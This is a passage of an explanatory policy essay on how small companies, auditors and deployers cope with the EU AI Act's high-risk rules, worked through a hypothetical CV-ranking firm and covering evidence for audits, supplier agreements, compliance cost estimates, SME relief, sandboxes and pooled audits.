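Schools that use AI to mark exams and clinics that use it to read scans are deployers. Deployers mainly have to follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. But they know little about a product they did not build, and they cannot demand much from the company that sells it. They do have the results, which the provider often lacks, so a teacher could mark 100 exams by hand and compare the grades with the tool's. But a clinic that sees three melanomas a year cannot estimate how often its software misses one, and has to rely on the provider's figures or on data from many clinics.

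Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most Annex III systems. This requirement would cover a state school's marking tool, but not a clinic's diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire for the assessment on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, which should show whether a school without a lawyer can complete it.

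Some deployers have more bargaining power than their providers. The German AI Association complains that large deployers use contracts to push their own duties onto small providers. A multinational employer might insist that the CV-ranking company take responsibility for how recruiters use the scores, although the company has no control over the recruiters.

Small audit firms have fixed costs of their own, such as accreditation, specialist staff and a set of test cases for each kind of product. Specialising would help, because a firm that audited only hiring tools could reuse its test CVs and would soon learn where such tools fail. Small firms are also more exposed to pressure from clients. If a firm has ten clients paying equal fees, losing one over a harsh report costs it a tenth of its revenue.

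Little research covers small organisations. Only one of the 14 practitioners whom Wang, Groth and colleagues interviewed worked at a company with fewer than 100 staff.

### The CV-ranking company's evidence inventory

Before paying for an audit, the company could list the evidence an auditor would want and who holds it.

| Who holds it | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its instructions to the model, scoring scheme and software versions; approvals and complaints; test CVs and results; logs of inputs and scores | Staff must start keeping records before anyone asks for them |
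| Its customers | Recruiters' decisions, the list of people interviewed, applicants' sex | Employers may not record these or may refuse to share them |
| The model supplier | Version history and notice of changes, known limitations, a description of the training data, the supplier's own test results | The company needs an agreement and has little bargaining power |
| Nobody who will provide it | The full training data, the model's weights, proof of which model produced each score | The supplier treats the first two as secrets, and the technology for the third is immature |
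| Nobody at all | The number of qualified applicants among those whose CVs no one read | Someone would have to read a sample |

With just the first two rows, an auditor can calculate selection rates for women and men, check whether someone approved each change to the instructions, and find out whether recruiters ever looked at candidates below the shortlist. The company can collect most of this evidence cheaply if it stores the full text of each request from the start and its contracts require employers to share outcomes.

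Without the supplier's version history, the company can still rerun a fixed set of CVs every week and watch for a shift in the scores. It cannot examine the model's internals to see whether postcode stands in for ethnicity, but it can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the postcode. These tests support narrower claims. The company could show that selection rates stayed within its threshold from March to May, but it should not state in its technical file that the model is free of bias, because it could not show that.

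The amended Act allows deployers as well as providers to process data on ethnicity to look for bias, under the same safeguards. An employer could therefore calculate selection rates by ethnic group and give the company only the totals, but the Act does not require it to do so.

### What Article 25 requires of suppliers

Article 25 of the AI Act helps with the third row of the table, but how much depends on what the company buys. If it bought access to an ordinary office chatbot and sold it under its own name as a recruitment tool, it would become the provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the chatbot's purpose. Under the amendment by the European Parliament and Council, the chatbot's original provider would then have to supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid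 these duties by including one sentence that clearly specifies that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A small customer that ignored this restriction would still have a high-risk product but would have no right to the original provider's help.

The company builds its own system around another firm's model, so the duty to make a written agreement applies instead. This duty covers even suppliers that exclude high-risk uses. However, it doesn't require a supplier to accept a customer, and a company that ranked CVs in breach of the supplier's terms of service could lose access to the model.

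The help that the agreement specifies must be "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". A supplier with thousands of customers will probably offer them all the same document and argue that it meets this test. A standard document could suit the CV-ranking company, since a promise of fixed versions and three months' notice of changes would fill its largest gap, and the company would be much less likely to get those terms by negotiating alone.

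The rule exempts people who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. For example, if the company uses an open-source program to extract text from PDF files, the volunteers who maintain it need not make an agreement with the company. The developer of an open general-purpose model must still make one, but a company that downloads the model from a public website may have trouble getting anyone to sign.

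An open-weight model would solve some of the company's evidence problems without an agreement. The company could keep one version for as long as it liked, fingerprint the file and let an auditor examine the weights. It would still know little about the training data, and it would have to pay for hardware and find someone to run the model.

The company can ask for information before December 2027. *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models must already document certain information for the businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of their training content. The Act exempts most open-source models from the documentation duty, but not from the summary. An auditor might learn from such a summary that the model was trained on public websites, but not how it came to score nurses' CVs as it does.

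### What compliance costs

No provider has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so all cost estimates are forecasts, and they differ greatly. The Commission's original impact assessment, which drew on a 2021 study, put the maximum cost for a company at €10,000. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission has since acknowledged that several of its estimates may be too low.

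The main dispute in 2021 was over whether to count the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes Ben Mueller, the author of a rival estimate, who included this cost and put it at hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff had left it out because they assumed that most companies making AI systems already had such a system. That may be true of medical device manufacturers, but a software company of 12 people probably doesn't have one. Intellera (2022) built on the Commission's study to estimate costs for SMEs and warned that high costs could cripple them.

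Most of the newer figures come from companies that sell software or advice. SoftwareSeni has published two sets, in *Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance* and *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB*. Jori (2026), in *Real EU AI Act Compliance Cost for a 5-Person Startup*, writes as an engineer who has prepared technical documentation for clients.

| Who made the estimate | Assumptions | Cost |
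|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | Quality management already in place | At most €10,000 |
| SoftwareSeni, *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs* | Self-assessment only | €9,500–14,500 per system, plus staff time |
| Jori | Five staff, one high-risk system, outside assessment | €50,000–80,000 or more in the first year |
| SoftwareSeni, *Budgeting* | New quality management system | €200,000–500,000, then €80,000–150,000 a year |
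| Standard Intelligence | 50 to 200 staff, one high-risk system | About €350,000 in the first year |

None of these fits the CV-ranking company exactly. Standard Intelligence bases its smallest profile on an organisation at least four times as large. Jori gives hiring as an example of a high-risk use but includes a third-party assessment, which is not available for hiring tools under the Act. SoftwareSeni's two articles also conflict with each other. One estimates €30,000–70,000 for self-assessment and €71,000 a year for maintaining a quality management system, while the other estimates €9,500–14,500 and €150,000.

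Even so, the estimates agree that an outside assessor is a fairly small part of the cost. SoftwareSeni puts a notified body's fee at €50,000–150,000, against €193,000–330,000 to set up quality management, and in Standard Intelligence's model, staff account for more than half of all spending. The CV-ranking company would not pay a notified body. Its costs would be mostly staff time, with some legal advice and perhaps a voluntary audit.

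The company might therefore spend tens of thousands of euros in the first year if it can keep its quality management simple, or a few hundred thousand if it has to build the kind of system the vendors describe. The actual cost depends largely on how much relief the amended Act gives in practice.

### The relief for small and mid-sized companies

The original Act let SMEs simplify their technical documentation. The amendment adds to this help and extends most of it to small mid-caps (SMCs). According to ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, SMCs have fewer than 750 employees and no more than about €150 million in turnover.

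| Relief | Who gets it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs and SMCs | They must use the Commission's form |
| Quality management in proportion to size | All providers, especially SMEs and SMCs | The same rigour and level of protection |
| Simplified versions of some quality management elements | SMEs without partner or linked companies | The Commission must say which elements |
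| Priority access to the Union-level sandbox | SMEs and SMCs | Only for certain systems |

The form covers the same elements as Annex IV in a simpler way, and notified bodies must accept it. This requirement protects a small maker of medical devices from an assessor who wants the full version, but it does not help the CV-ranking company, whose assessment involves no notified body. The Commission appears not to have published the form as of early December 2026. A company that wants to simplify its documentation must use the form, so for now it can only prepare the full version or wait.

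The original Act reserved the simplified version of quality management for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, so a company of 12 was too big. It now qualifies, unless ownership ties make it a partner or linked company of another business under EU rules. But the German AI Association expects assessors to rely more on the Commission's guidance than on the statute, and wants concrete examples of what a small firm may leave out.

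The change seems modest for SMCs. The European Commission counted 8,250 that would benefit, and Niestadt reports an expected total saving of €2.5 million, or about €300 each. Most presumably sell no high-risk AI, so the few that do would save more. SMCs also gain a lower ceiling on many fines. The ceiling is now the smaller of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, as it already was for SMEs.

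A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a company develops and tests a new system for a limited time before sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The AI Office may set one up for the whole EU, but only for systems that it supervises itself. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, or that form part of a very large platform or search engine. The CV-ranking company uses another firm's model, so it cannot use its priority access to this sandbox, and neither can most small companies that build on hosted models. The Commission has also spoken of opening the sandbox in 2028, after the duties for recruitment tools begin.

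The company could apply to a national sandbox instead. Every member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, four months before the duties start. The German AI Association wanted companies that complete a sandbox to gain a presumption of conformity, but the amendment does not provide for this. ACT adds that nobody yet knows how hard it will be for a small team to get in.

American frontier laws handle size more bluntly, with a revenue threshold. Illinois will require audits only from developers with revenue above $500 million, and California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers above that amount. This is reasonable for catastrophic risk as long as dangerous models are expensive to build. It would be a poor rule for hiring tools, because a small firm can affect many people. The CV-ranking company has 12 staff, but if each of its 30 customers receives 5,000 CVs a year,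 it ranks 150,000 CVs a year.

### Whether lighter paperwork weakens protection

Those 150,000 people are the best argument against relief based on size, because an applicant whom the tool ranks last is no better off if the provider is small. Niestadt reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC objected to extending the special regime to SMCs. The Commission did not prepare a separate impact assessment of the amendment, which might have answered this objection.

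The German AI Association replies that excessive quality management uses up money and time that should go into product development and safety testing. This is plausible for a company of 12, where the engineer who writes the procedures would probably also run the tests. But the relief does not require a company to use the saved time for testing rather than, for example, sales.

The association itself warns that the form could become meaningless if it asked for too little. The effect on audits depends on which parts the Commission shortens. An auditor would lose little if the company described its staff structure in one paragraph instead of ten pages, but would lose a great deal without the dated test reports, the record of changes or the list of risks, because those can reveal a test that nobody ran. A form that kept these in full and cut the descriptions would make the company easier to audit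 and cheaper to run. If the Commission shortened every part equally, BEUC would have the stronger argument.

### Shared templates, tests and audits

Small companies could also share some of the work. In the Commission's consultation, SMEs asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, and ACT complains that they mostly got changes to the law. The Commission does run a help desk and an information platform, which it launched in October 2025 according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). These can reduce what a company spends on finding out what the law requires. Templates can go further by supplying the questions a company needs to answer, but they do harm when they also supply the answers, as the identical SOC 2 reports show.

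A shared test suite might save more. A trade association could pay recruiters to label several thousand CVs for common jobs, and every small provider could then test against them. Labelling costs the same whether one company uses the CVs or fifty do, though this argument rests more on arithmetic than on experience. The shared CVs might differ from those a tool handles in practice. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks bore little resemblance to real queries, so each company would still need some CVs from its own customers. Companies might also tune their tools to a published suite, so the association could keep part of it secret.

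Public testing facilities are less useful to the CV-ranking company. The EU has co-funded facilities for AI in health, manufacturing, agriculture and cities, but none for recruitment. The health facilities may suit a small maker of medical software. A recruitment facility would be most useful for testing ethnic bias, because small companies struggle to meet the security rules for ethnicity data. But companies could not give the facility their own data, because the Act forbids providers that process ethnicity data for bias testing from passing it to anyone else. The facility would have to use invented CVs or recruit volunteers.

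Pooled audits have the strongest evidence, though it comes from other settings. Twenty companies that use the same hosted model could share one audit of it, each paying €5,000 if the audit cost €100,000. A supplier would also find it harder to refuse twenty customers than one. The shared audit could cover the model's limitations and how the supplier handles changes, but not the CV-ranking company's own instructions, which may introduce a bias that the other 19 products do not have. New York's pooled bias audits carry the same risk, because the combined ratio can look good even when one employer's ratio is bad.

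Auditors paid from a central pool in Gujarat reported much more truthfully, but their audits cost nearly twice as much as the old ones. A similar scheme could also raise audit costs for small AI companies, which would probably need public money or a contribution from the large model suppliers to afford it.
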